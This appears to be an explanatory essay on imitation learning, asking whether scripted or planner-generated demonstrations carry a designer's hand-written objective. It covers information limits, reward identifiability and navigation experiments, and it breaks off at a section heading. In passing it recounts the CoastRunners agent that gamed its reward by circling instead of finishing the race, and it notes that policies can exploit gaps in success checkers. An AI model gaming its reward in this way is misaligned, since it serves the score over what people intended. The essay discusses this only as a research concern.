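# Do Scripted Expert Demonstrations Bring Back a Hand-Written Reward?

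## What scripted demonstrations are, and why demonstrations were thought to avoid writing a reward

Imitation learning trains a robot or software agent from recorded examples of a task, called demonstrations. A demonstration is a sequence of observations, each paired with the action the demonstrator took. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. An engineer has to write the formula for that score, called the reward function, and a good formula is hard to write for many everyday tasks. Demonstrations seem to spare the engineer this work, since anyone who can do the task only has to do it while a computer records.

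Many demonstrations, however, do not come from people. Some come from a scripted expert, which is a planner or hand-written program that carries out the task. Others come from a trained expert, an agent that engineers first trained on an explicit reward and then recorded. In both cases, somebody wrote down an objective. An engineer who collects demonstrations to avoid writing a reward may therefore still be training on behavior that came from one.

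### The basic terms

A reward function gives a number to every moment of a task, such as a household robot carrying a cup of tea from the kitchen counter to a person in an armchair. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the form R(s) = w · φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of measurable features of the situation s, such as whether the cup has arrived, how much tea is on the floor and how close the robot's arm is to the person's head. The list w contains a weight for each feature. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards a little less than earlier ones. The engineer's difficulty is choosing the weights, which means deciding, for example, how many seconds of delay a spilled spoonful is worth.

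Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, does not use w. A person guides the robot through the delivery, say fifty times, while a computer records the camera images and arm commands. A neural network then learns to predict the person's command from each image. Training minimises the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs, where π(a|s) is the probability that the network assigns to the recorded action a in situation s. This expression has no terms for tea, floor or armchair. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) notes that the method is often unreliable because prediction errors compound over an episode. One small mistake puts the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, which makes its next prediction worse.

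Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, as Ng and Russell defined it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). If the recorded cup always takes the long way round the armchair, an inference program would put a positive weight on distance from the person. An agent trained on that reward could then behave sensibly in a different living room. The inference rarely has a single answer, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, as the survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) points out.

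### The case for showing a task

The classic argument for demonstrations uses driving as its example. A driver on a highway has to balance following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng wrote that although they could drive competently, they did not believe they could specify a reward function for driving well. They observed that in practice engineers adjust the weights on such factors by hand until the behaviour looks right. Someone teaching a young adult to drive demonstrates it rather than listing weights.

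Household robots have the same problem. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes a robot arm that must keep away from objects, give fragile ones a wider berth, and stay at a comfortable distance from a person, especially the head. Changing the reward's weights to fix the motion in one room often breaks it in another. In the paper's user studies, some people wrote a separate reward for each environment, which software then combined. They needed 51.4% less time on average than people who wrote one reward for all the environments, and the results lost 69.8% less of the achievable reward in new environments. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from using one formula for every environment. Some of what people want may also be impossible to measure, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example given in the survey *Physical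 AI* (2026).

Demonstrating a behaviour is not always easier than scoring it. Ratner and colleagues caution that a supervisor may recognise the right behaviour in a complex situation without being able to demonstrate it. When the argument for demonstrations does hold, it holds because the demonstrator is a person. A driver's steering reflects her trade-offs even if she can't state them. A path planner has no unstated preferences, so if its programmer forgot to account for the person's head, the planner will pass close to it whenever that route is shorter.

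Abbeel and Ng's experiments included both an expert computed from a written reward and a human demonstrator. In the first experiment, the task was to move around a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 blocks. Abbeel and Ng drew random reward weights for the blocks and used the best policy for those weights as the expert. In the second, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many other cars as possible. They could score the grid learner exactly because they had written the reward. For the driving, they reported that the learned styles resembled the demonstrated ones and explained that there was no true reward to score them against. Scripted and trained experts appeal to researchers partly because they come with a known standard for scoring the learner.

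Behavioural cloning began with scripted demonstrations. In the late 1980s, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* trained a small network to steer a van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, each labelled by a rule that chose the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. No human driver took part in the training, and the network drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods.

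Pomerleau later gave this scheme up. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* he reported that a network trained on synthetic roads with gentle curves handled a sharp one badly, and that multi-lane roads would have needed a prohibitively complex image generator. He switched to recording a person at the wheel, and the network learned to drive in about five minutes. This created a new problem, because a person who keeps to the centre of the road never shows how to get back to it. He therefore shifted each camera image sideways in software, seven steps to the left and seven to the right, and computed a corrected steering direction for each shifted copy. As a result, fourteen of every fifteen training examples combined a human decision with a written rule.

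### Who or what demonstrates

Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot directly, remains the standard source of demonstrations for robot arms, but it is slow. *MimicGen* (Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) cites one effort that took nearly a year and a half to collect demonstrations for a handful of kitchens. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team notes in its monograph *Physical AI* (2026) that teleoperation also does not record pure human skill, because the delay, the camera view and the mapping from hand to gripper all shape the motion.

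Motion planners are the main automatic substitute. A planner reads the exact positions of all objects from a simulator and computes a collision-free, typically short path to a goal. The Shanghai team observes that planners produce smoother and more direct motions than an operator would. Rule-based programs are cruder and follow steps such as moving above the object, descending, closing the gripper, and lifting. They also work outside simulators. In BridgeData V2, a widely used collection of real robot recordings, about one run in six is scripted (9,731 scripted runs and 50,365 teleoperated ones).

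The dependence on a reward is most obvious when the expert is a trained agent. In their study of imitation methods, Orsini and colleagues trained an agent on the score built into each of five simulated walking and running tasks, then recorded 11 of its runs per task as demonstrations. They also had recordings from both a trained agent and a human operator for two robotic-hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail.

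Language models have recently begun to produce demonstrations, mostly by writing scripts. In Agentic RSR, a system the Shanghai team describes, a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra turns a video of a robot's workspace into a simulated scene and develops a control program by running it there. Of 18 tasks, 10 succeeded in simulation, and 8 of those also succeeded on the real robots. When the learner is a language model, the demonstration is text, often written by another model. Engineers call training on another model's output distillation.

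Some systems combine scripted and human demonstrations. In *TANDEM* (2026), a planner does the routine picking and placing in a long task, and a teleoperator does the stages the planner cannot. The recordings are used to fine-tune a vision-language-action model, a pretrained network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions. All of that model's earlier training data came from human teleoperation, so the designers used examples from that data to make the planner's motions more like a person's.

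MimicGen, the best-known hybrid, generates many demonstrations from a few human ones. For most tasks, one operator recorded 10 demonstrations. The system cuts each into segments, one for each object, such as a mug or a drawer, that the arm deals with in turn. To produce a new demonstration, it places the objects in new positions, picks a recorded segment for each, and adjusts the motion so that the gripper keeps the same position and angle relative to the object as in the recording. In matrix form, the new gripper pose is the new object pose times the inverse of the old object pose times the old gripper pose. Straight-line movements join the segments. The robot then carries out the combined motion, and the system keeps the run if the task succeeds.

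This method turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 across 18 tasks. On a threading task, a policy trained on the 10 originals succeeded 19.3% of the time, and one trained on 1,000 generated runs succeeded 98.0% of the time. Mandlekar and colleagues also compared 200 generated demonstrations with 200 human ones and found similar success rates on most of the tasks they tried. The generated motions are human motions that a program has moved and joined, so this is not a comparison of scripts with people. The Shanghai team notes that the output recombines the strategies in the original recordings and adds no new ones.

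Such data are also no longer limited to training for single tasks. The same monograph reports that a model pretrained only on the 630,000 simulated trajectories of InternData-A1 matched π0, a well-known vision-language-action model pretrained largely on real-robot data. How scripts shape a learner therefore matters beyond small laboratory tasks.

### Where the designer's choices get in

The designer of a scripted demonstration chooses the script's goal, how it carries out the task, what information it can use, and which of its runs to keep. For example, in *SynthDemo-RL*, Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026) set out to adapt a vision-language-action model to new tasks without new human demonstrations. They say that demonstrations, unlike hand-tuned rewards, need no reward design for each task, but their automated teacher contains many design decisions of that kind.

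Its aim comes from the task definition, which names an object and the region where the object must end up. This amounts to a reward of 1 if the object is in the region and 0 if it is not, and the team later uses a binary success reward to refine the student by reinforcement learning. ALVINN's aim was the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. A trained expert's aim is its whole reward function, including every weight the designer chose. For the tea robot, an aim of "cup on the side table" does not account for the person's head.

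The task's goal doesn't specify how the robot should move, so the script has to. Kingetsu's teacher approaches an object, grasps it (from above by default), lifts it and places it. When an attempt fails, a language model revises the order of the steps and settings such as how deep the fingers reach. The task doesn't require a grasp from above, but a learner trained on examples that nearly all use one is likely to copy it. The scripted movements can also make the task harder to learn. On real arms, Mandlekar and colleagues lengthened the straight-line movements that join segments from 5 steps to 50 for safety. Their policies then succeeded in only 36% of stacking trials and 14% of coffee-making trials, far below the simulated results. They suspect these joining movements were the problem, since the camera image gives the learner little information about why the arm is moving as it does.

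A script usually has information that the learner will not have, called privileged information. Kingetsu's teacher reads true object positions, exact depth and object outlines from the simulator, while the student gets two camera views, the state of its own arm and the instruction. A script that is given the cup's position never has to search for it, so its demonstrations contain no examples of searching, which limits what any learner can recover from them.

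Finally, somebody decides which runs to keep, usually with a success checker, which is code that judges success from the simulator's state. On one group of tasks, Kingetsu's teacher succeeded in only 43.0% of single attempts, but the student received only successful demonstrations. Discarding failures can also narrow the data in less obvious ways. In a hard version of MimicGen's gear-assembly task, 8.2% of attempts succeeded, and more than 850 of the 1,000 runs kept came from 3 human recordings. For another assembly task, MimicGen divided the possible starting arrangements into coarse bins, and the kept runs covered 43.5% of the bins. MimicGen adds that a run can pass even if the arm knocks into something irrelevant to the task.

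These influences also affect human demonstrations. Operators have habits, a control interface limits what they perceive, and collectors throw away bad runs. The clearest difference from scripted demonstrations is in the aim, because a designer who asks an operator to bring tea lets the operator decide how much each consideration matters.

### One question in three parts

Whether scripted demonstrations bring back a hand-written reward depends on whether the written objective shapes the data, whether the learner absorbs that objective, and whether the learner then serves human intent worse than one trained on human demonstrations would. Human intent here means what people want from the task, including preferences nobody has written down.

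For most scripted experts, the answer to the question about the data is yes, almost by construction. For example, a planner that minimises path length produces short paths. How much is written by hand varies, and in MimicGen it is only the order of the segments, the joins and the filter. This answer doesn't settle either of the other two questions.

Behavioural cloning copies actions, and the same action can fit many objectives. A network trained on shortest-path tea deliveries might take short routes in a new house, in which case it has learned something like the planner's objective. It might just as well have learned a habit of turning left at the fridge. Or it might copy badly because the planner used information that the camera doesn't show. Telling these cases apart requires experiments that change the script but not the learner, or that test the learner in situations where the objective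 and the habit would lead to different actions.

Either scripted or human demonstrations may come closer to what people want. A written objective may capture it very nearly, as when the task is to put a peg in a hole. Human demonstrations, meanwhile, include people's mistakes. Pomerleau had to replace some of his training examples at random so that the driver's momentary steering errors would not accumulate. Equal success rates don't show that the two kinds of demonstration reflect human intent equally well, because a success checker typically measures the same completion that the script was written to achieve. A fair comparison therefore has to measure something that the script's author left out.

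## What theory says a scripted demonstration can carry

A learner can pick up a preference from demonstrations only if the demonstrations depend on that preference. For scripted demonstrations, information theory turns this requirement into an upper limit on how much the learner can pick up about the preference. The limit rests on one assumption about where the data came from, which many practical systems violate.

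### The information limit

Let H be what the tea robot's owner wants, S the script, and D the demonstrations the script produces. The mutual information I(H;D) measures, in bits, how much the demonstrations reduce an observer's uncertainty about H. It is zero if the demonstrations would look the same whatever the owner wanted.

The assumption is that H affects D only through S. A designer finds out or guesses what the owner wants and writes a script, and a computer then runs it. Once the script exists, the owner's wishes make no further difference to the recordings. So I(H;D|S), the information that D adds for someone who already has the script, is zero. The information that S and D together hold about H splits up in two ways:

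I(H;S) + I(H;D|S) = I(H;D) + I(H;S|D)

The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right cannot be negative. Therefore I(H;D) ≤ I(H;S), which is the data processing inequality.

This limit doesn't depend on the size of D or on the learning method. Ten thousand runs give a learner a better picture of the script than ten do, but they can't contain more information about the owner than the script does. If the designer would have written the same script for an owner who minds having a rug crossed and an owner who doesn't, no amount of data from that script helps to tell the two owners apart.

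That condition is stricter than it looks, because leaving something out can be informative. A designer who tests her script in rooms with rugs might well have added a rug penalty if the owner needed one. Suppose she would add it 80% of the time for an owner who minds, and never for one who doesn't. If the script has no penalty, the odds that the owner minds fall to one fifth of what they were.

Ratner and colleagues base their method for combining rewards on this idea, treating a written reward as an observation about the true one. In their model, a designer picks a written reward with probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the true reward of the path that the written reward produces in the training scene, and β is the designer's assumed competence. A written weight is then evidence only about things that made a difference in that scene. Their example is a self-driving car whose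 designer wrote its reward in clear weather and didn't specify that the car should slow down on a wet road. A script can therefore contain much of the owner's intent, but it is most limited on whatever its author never considered.

### A rug and two routes

Suppose the tea robot can reach the armchair by a 4-step route that crosses a rug or a 6-step route that goes around it. A planner that minimizes the number of steps always crosses the rug, whether or not the owner minds. An observer using Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that she minds by the probability of the observed route if she minds, divided by its probability if she doesn't. Both probabilities are 1, so even a thousand recordings would not change the odds.

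Suppose the owner now carries the tea herself while a computer records her. In a common model of human choice, the probability of each option is proportional to exp(−cost). If she cares about the rug, that adds, say, 5 to the cost of crossing it.

| Who carries the tea | Cost of short route | Cost of long route | Probability of long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who minds the rug | 4 + 5 = 9 | 6 | 1/(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.95 |
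| Owner who doesn't mind | 4 | 6 | 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12 |
| Planner, for either owner | 4 | 6 | 0 |

One detour by the owner multiplies the odds that she minds by 0.95/0.12, or about 8. From even odds, the probability rises to 89% after one detour and 98% after two. A single crossing would divide the odds by about 19. In terms of the inequality, settling whether she minds takes one bit, starting from even odds. One human delivery supplies about 0.6 of a bit on average, and the planner's deliveries supply none.

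These numbers depend on the choice model. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes it as noisy rationality, meaning that people tend towards the better option but sometimes miss. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that the same formula is standard in economics, where the randomness stands for things the chooser can see but the observer can't. Either way, somebody has to specify how consistent the person is. If costs count half as much in her choices, a detour multiplies the odds by only 3, and if they count twice as much, by 55.

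The planner's data don't show whether the owner minds because the planner's cost has no rug term. Adding randomness alone would not help. If the planner chose routes by the same exp(−cost) formula, still without a rug term, it would take the long route 12% of the time whether or not the owner minded. If a designer instead added a rug penalty of 5 when the owner minds and none otherwise, one run would show whether the owner minds, even with a fully predictable planner.

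Scripted data can also mislead. The odds stay unchanged only if the calculation accounts for the planner's lack of a rug term. An inference program that treats the recordings as the owner's own choices divides the odds that she minds by about 19 at each crossing, so after three crossings they are more than 6,000 to 1 against. When the assumption about the source is wrong, more scripted data produce more confidence in the wrong answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes the general problem. When behaviour does not come from the assumed decision model, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the agent's own.

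### Other ways for intent to reach the learner

Most current systems learn from more than the script's output. If C is everything else the learner receives that depends on the owner's wishes, the same reasoning gives I(H;D,C) ≤ I(H;S,C), so a preference missing from the script can still reach the learner through C.

Pretraining is probably the largest such source. A vision-language-action model has often learned from human recordings before anyone fine-tunes it on scripted ones, as in the TANDEM system. Language models have been trained on a great deal of text about what people do and don't want on their rugs. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a hopeful version of this route, in which a few labelled examples of preferences and biases might let an algorithm use psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction as real information about what people want. In his pessimistic version,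 preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate, and the algorithm makes large errors in cases the labels don't cover. The essay does not test either scenario.

Behavioural cloning can also train away a pretrained model's existing behaviour. Suppose a pretrained model would go round the rug 90% of the time, and a designer fine-tunes it on a thousand planner runs that all cross the rug. The training loss is lowest when the model gives crossing a probability of 1, so training pushes it towards crossing in similar rooms, whatever it had learned before. Theory does not settle how far the change spreads to other rooms.

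An instruction such as "Bring the tea and keep off the rug" can also convey the preference, by putting it directly into the learner's input. But if the recordings pair this instruction with a planner that crosses the rug anyway, the learner gets evidence that the second half of the instruction does not affect the action.

The choice of scenes can also depend on H. A designer who knows that the owner minds rug crossings might use only rooms where the shortest route misses the rug, so the recordings contain no crossings. Someone who watches the recordings and deletes the crossings adds information about the preference in a similar way. Choosing scenes is a fragile way to convey the preference, because "avoid rugs" and "take the shortest route" lead to the same actions in those rooms. In a room where the shortest route does cross a rug, the learner could follow either rule.

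### Recovering the objective of a known expert

Even with unlimited data from a scripted expert, inverse reinforcement learning recovers something less specific than the formula in the source code.

Ng and Russell made this ambiguity the key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they characterised the whole set of rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. Every such set includes a reward of zero everywhere, since all behaviours do equally well under it. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a less obvious family of changes with the same property. Each uses a function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each situation, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which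 the agent discounts each later step. The best behaviour stays the same because the additions cancel along any route except at its ends. They also proved that any other kind of addition can change the best behaviour in some environment.

Suppose one reward formula subtracts 5 when the robot steps onto the rug and another subtracts 5 when it steps off, with no discounting. Any route from the kitchen to the armchair that gets onto the rug also gets off it, so both formulas give every complete delivery the same total, and recordings of such deliveries can't show which formula is right. The difference might show up in a new task. If the robot can leave the tea on a table that stands on the rug or on an equally close one beside it, only the penalty for stepping on keeps it off the rug.

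Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, gave a complete description for experts that choose with some randomness. If π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in situation s, the rewards that explain its behaviour are exactly those of the form

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Here λ sets the amount of randomness, T(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and the sum runs over all s′. The function v gives the value of each situation, including all the reward still to come. Any choice of v works, so an observer who sees what the expert does cannot tell how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from where it leads.

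Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n situations and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so the behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. More data cannot help, because no estimator can distinguish two rewards that produce the same distribution of recordings, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous situations and actions, and adds that the reward is also undetermined for events that the expert's behaviour never produces. A program that must output a single reward has to pick one by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule, which makes the answer unique but adds no evidence about the expert.

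Demonstrations from different environments add evidence about the reward. Cao and colleagues proved that observing an expert pursue the same reward under two discount rates, or under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, determines that reward up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure. The program first cycles through the available environments to estimate the reward roughly, then requests demonstrations in whichever environment would reveal most about the parts still uncertain. It learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with. The paper also shows that some components of the reward cannot be estimated in a given environment, however many demonstrations one collects there.

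Villin and colleagues wanted to use fewer human demonstrations because each one takes a skilled operator's time. Scripted demonstrations don't, and a designer can run a script in a thousand different rooms overnight. But most planners are deterministic, while these theorems assume an expert with some randomness. Cao and colleagues write that one can say very little about the reward of a deterministic expert. For example, a planner with a rug penalty of 5 always accepts a detour of 2 extra steps, but so does a planner with a penalty of 3 or 50. A person's inconsistency reveals more. Under the exp(−cost) model, the log odds of a detour equal the penalty minus 2, so an owner who goes round 95% of the time has a penalty of about 5.

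*Human irrationality* (2021) gives a related example where a person near a hole could go for one of two rewards. A rational agent moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, but an optimistic person takes the risk and goes for the larger one, so an observer can tell which reward she prefers.

Varying the rooms solves much of this problem. If a planner takes detours of up to 4 extra steps to avoid the rug but crosses it when the detour takes 6, its rug penalty lies between 4 and 6. With enough variety, an inference program could recover a script's objective quite closely, and in that case scripted demonstrations would bring back a hand-written reward almost literally. The recovered formula would still be the designer's, so if the designer left out a rug term, even perfect inference would return a rug penalty of zero.

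### Human goals and human errors

Recordings of people raise a different problem because the owner's preferences and mistakes both affect what she does, and the recordings don't separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann formalise this problem by splitting behaviour into a reward function and a decision procedure, which turns the reward into actions and includes all of the person's biases. Any reward fits any behaviour if one is free to choose the decision procedure. An owner who walks round the rug may dislike crossing it and choose sensibly, or she may equally love walking on rugs and reliably do the opposite of what she wants.

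These explanations predict the same behaviour in every room, so varying the environment does not help distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the consequence as regret, the amount by which behaviour falls short of the best achievable. Without some assumption about the demonstrator's decision procedure, a robot that maximises the reward it has inferred could have a regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

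Scientists usually choose between competing explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find that favoring simplicity does not solve the problem. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that the owner wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, or that her only wish is to do whatever she does. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the decision procedure also adds very little length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a preference from its opposite.

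They prove that the useless explanations are close to the simplest, given a reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated. They argue that a sensible explanation has to quantify every bias, such as how far the last digits of someone's social security number shift what she will pay for chocolate and for wine. But a complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, but we can resolve that problem with the modest assumption that people choose what they want more often than what they don't.

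Armstrong and Mindermann accept that assumptions of this kind can work. People routinely judge one another's preferences and often agree, which suggests they share assumptions beyond simplicity. The exp(−cost) model is one such assumption, and it has been useful at large scale. Rawat and Rust report that an inverse reinforcement learning system for Google Maps estimated 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. However, choosing a route is a familiar task, and most travellers are reasonably good at it. Armstrong and Mindermann worry more about tasks that people find hard, where errors are more likely to be systematic.

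Researchers have also tried to learn the errors from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports mixed results from trying to learn the demonstrator's whole planning procedure. A learned procedure could beat a wrong assumption about the bias, but making the planner learnable meant replacing exact planning with an approximation, and the loss from that approximation outweighed the gain from a better model of the person. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) fits only a single number for how consistent the person is. In simulations, this improved what a program could infer from biased comparisons between options.

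The same paper observes that a bias can affect one kind of feedback more than another. Someone with a mistaken idea of how the robot moves will give poor demonstrations, since a demonstration requires planning a whole path, but her other kinds of feedback may suffer less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling imperfect people assumed that their behaviour stays the same over time. That assumption fails for a new owner who takes the long route because she hasn't yet discovered the short one.

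Most of this difficulty disappears for a scripted expert. Its decision procedure is in the source code, so anyone can separate the script's objective from its mistakes fairly cleanly. But that objective is the designer's, which is a drawback for someone who wants a robot to act on human preferences. Human recordings do depend on the right preferences, but isolating them takes assumptions that the recordings cannot confirm.

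### Copying and optimising

Behavioural cloning doesn't need to separate goals from errors because it copies both. A clone of the owner who minds the rug crosses it about 5% of the time, as she does, and a clone of the planner always crosses. An agent that correctly inferred the owner's penalty of 5 and then minimised cost would never cross in that room, so it would do better than she does. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* credits Syed and Schapire (2007) with showing that some methods can outperform their demonstrator in this way.

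Inferring a reward helps most when circumstances change, because a cloned policy is, as Villin and colleagues put it, tied to the dynamics it was trained on. Economists face the same choice between summarising behaviour and explaining it. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which had taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data could hardly show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what car owners wanted under the existing tax, then calculated how they would behave under other rates.

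The ability to adapt also creates a risk. An agent that optimises a reward looks for whatever scores highest, including actions that no demonstrator took. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. Training would not push a clone of an ordinary player towards that loop, because the training loss measures only how well the clone predicts the player's recorded moves. The clone will make mistakes, and they may compound, but its training does not steer them towards a higher score.

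A policy cloned from scripted demonstrations therefore learns the behaviour that the script's objective produced, without being pushed to exploit that objective. But if the demonstrator is a trained expert that has already found the loop, the clone copies the loop from its recordings. Many designers also run reinforcement learning after cloning, as Kingetsu's team did with a binary success reward. The policy is then trained to score highly, so it can learn to exploit any gap between the success checker and what people want. Even selecting successful runs before cloning is a weak form of optimisation.

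A clone of a planner may still pursue the planner's objective in new houses, because working out short routes is an efficient way to predict what a planner will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this kind of uncertainty by examining which actions an AI system might take in a changed environment, given that an observer has seen its behaviour but is unsure of its internal model of the world.

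### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Copying and learning a reward are less distinct in the mathematics than in practice. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) examine supervised fine-tuning in *Beyond Imitation*. This is the usual name for behavioural cloning when the learner is a language model. The situation s is the text so far, and the action a is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Li and colleagues prove that, without discounting and with a simple reward regulariser, fine-tuning has the same objective as inverse soft Q-learning, a method of inverse reinforcement learning.

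The proof starts from the scores Q(s,a) that the network gives to each possible next token. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s,a) over all tokens. The network's predicted probability then satisfies log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). If Q(s,a) is read as an immediate reward r(s,a) plus the value V(s′) of the longer text that results, it follows that

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The last two terms have the potential-based form that Ng and colleagues described, so the log-probabilities of a fine-tuned model are a version of a reward that explains the demonstrations. In one example, Li and colleagues changed an overtime rate from 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct answer to a pay calculation. A reward computed from the fine-tuned model was low at the wrong digit and changed little for most of the other tokens.

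The equation rearranges the formula that Cao and colleagues derived, with λ and γ both set to 1. Any policy that gives every action some probability has a reward of this kind. The reward describes the policy, but its existence doesn't show that the fine-tuned model searches for text that scores higher on it.

Li and colleagues tested what happens when such a search does begin. They fine-tuned four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 example answers, then ran reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The reward for each token was its log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning. GPT-4o judged the resulting models against their fine-tuned starting points on three sets of test prompts, and their win rates ranged from 55.2% to 66.8%. Both training stages relied on the same demonstrations, so the improvement came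 from optimising the reward.

Optimising a reward supplied by the demonstrations also caused a failure. When Li and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's log-probability alone as the reward, win rates fell to between 40.3% and 50.6%, with 11 of the 12 below 50%. They attribute this to a bias towards short answers. A log-probability is never above zero, so an extra token can never raise the total. In Cao and colleagues' setting, a policy is optimal for its own log-probabilities only when the objective also includes a bonus for randomness. Without that bonus, maximising log-probability favours the few most likely answers and gives short ones an advantage.

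Li and colleagues also derive a condition under which such optimisation is safe. If training raises the recovered reward by m, the true reward rises by at least m − 2Hε, where H here is the length of the answer in tokens and ε is the largest error in the recovered reward for any token. If the answer is 500 tokens long and ε is 0.01, the recovered reward must rise by more than 10 before the formula guarantees any gain in the true reward. The true reward here is the one that explains the demonstrations, and it may differ from what people want. Li and colleagues took their demonstrations from Open-Orca, a collection that includes answers written by language models, so the reward they recovered partly describes how those models write.

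## Navigation experiments: shortest-path planners against human searchers

Object search in a simulated house lets researchers compare scripted and human demonstrations directly. The simulator can compute the shortest route to any object, and a person can steer the same simulated robot through a web browser. Researchers can train the same network separately on each kind of recording and count how often each version finds the object.

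### The object-search task

The agent starts at a random spot in a house it has never seen. It receives a category, such as "chair" or "plant", and has 500 steps to find an object of that kind. In the usual version, each step moves it 25 cm forward, turns it 30 degrees, tilts its camera or ends the run. A run succeeds if the agent stops within 1 metre of such an object, at a spot where it could see the object by turning. The agent has a camera and often a sensor for its position relative to the start, but no map.

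Researchers also report success weighted by path length (SPL). A successful run scores the length of the shortest possible route divided by the length of the route taken, and a failed run scores zero. SPL is the average score over all runs.

In *Habitat-Web*, Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues (2022) measured how much searching the task takes. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to steer the robot using only the view from its camera. They also wrote a planner that read the simulator's map and followed the shortest route to the nearest matching object. The human runs averaged 243 steps and brought 67.7% of the navigable area into view, compared with 67 steps and 33.2% for the planner. In houses set aside for testing, people found the object 93.7% of the time, with an SPL of 42.5%. In their successful runs, the shortest route was on average less than half as long as the one they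 took.

The shortest-path planner is given the object's position, so, like any script with that information, it never has to search. Its recordings therefore never show the robot looking into a room and leaving again.

### What happens when a learner without the map clones the planner

Suppose the tea robot has to fetch a mug. It starts in a hall with the kitchen on the left and the living room on the right, and the mug is equally likely to be in either room. The planner turns left in half of the recordings and right in the other half, but the camera image in the hall is the same in both. The cloning loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match these frequencies, so the network learns to turn left half the time.

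In a new house, the clone therefore picks the wrong room half the time. Suppose it walks into the kitchen and the mug isn't there. The planner never enters a wrong room, so no recording shows a robot finding nothing and coming back out. The clone might circle the kitchen, stop beside a bowl or wander out again, and its training gives little guidance on which to do.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls the first part of this process policy averaging, and the resulting shortfall the imitation gap. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) describes it formally. For each history τ of observations, cloning chooses the action probabilities q that minimise

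E[D(π\*(·|s), q)], with s drawn from b(τ)

Here π\*(·|s) is what the expert does in the true situation s, b(τ) is the learner's belief about which situation it is in, and D measures the difference between two probability distributions. With the log loss of behavioural cloning, the best q is the expert's behaviour averaged over that belief. This average can leave out the action the learner most needs. A robot without a map might do best to glance through the kitchen door before committing to a route, but the planner never does this in either kind of house, so the average gives it a probability of zero.

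The clone fails more often in larger houses. If reaching the object takes three such two-way choices, and the clone never recovers from a wrong one, it succeeds in one run out of eight.

### Habitat-Web and PIRLNav

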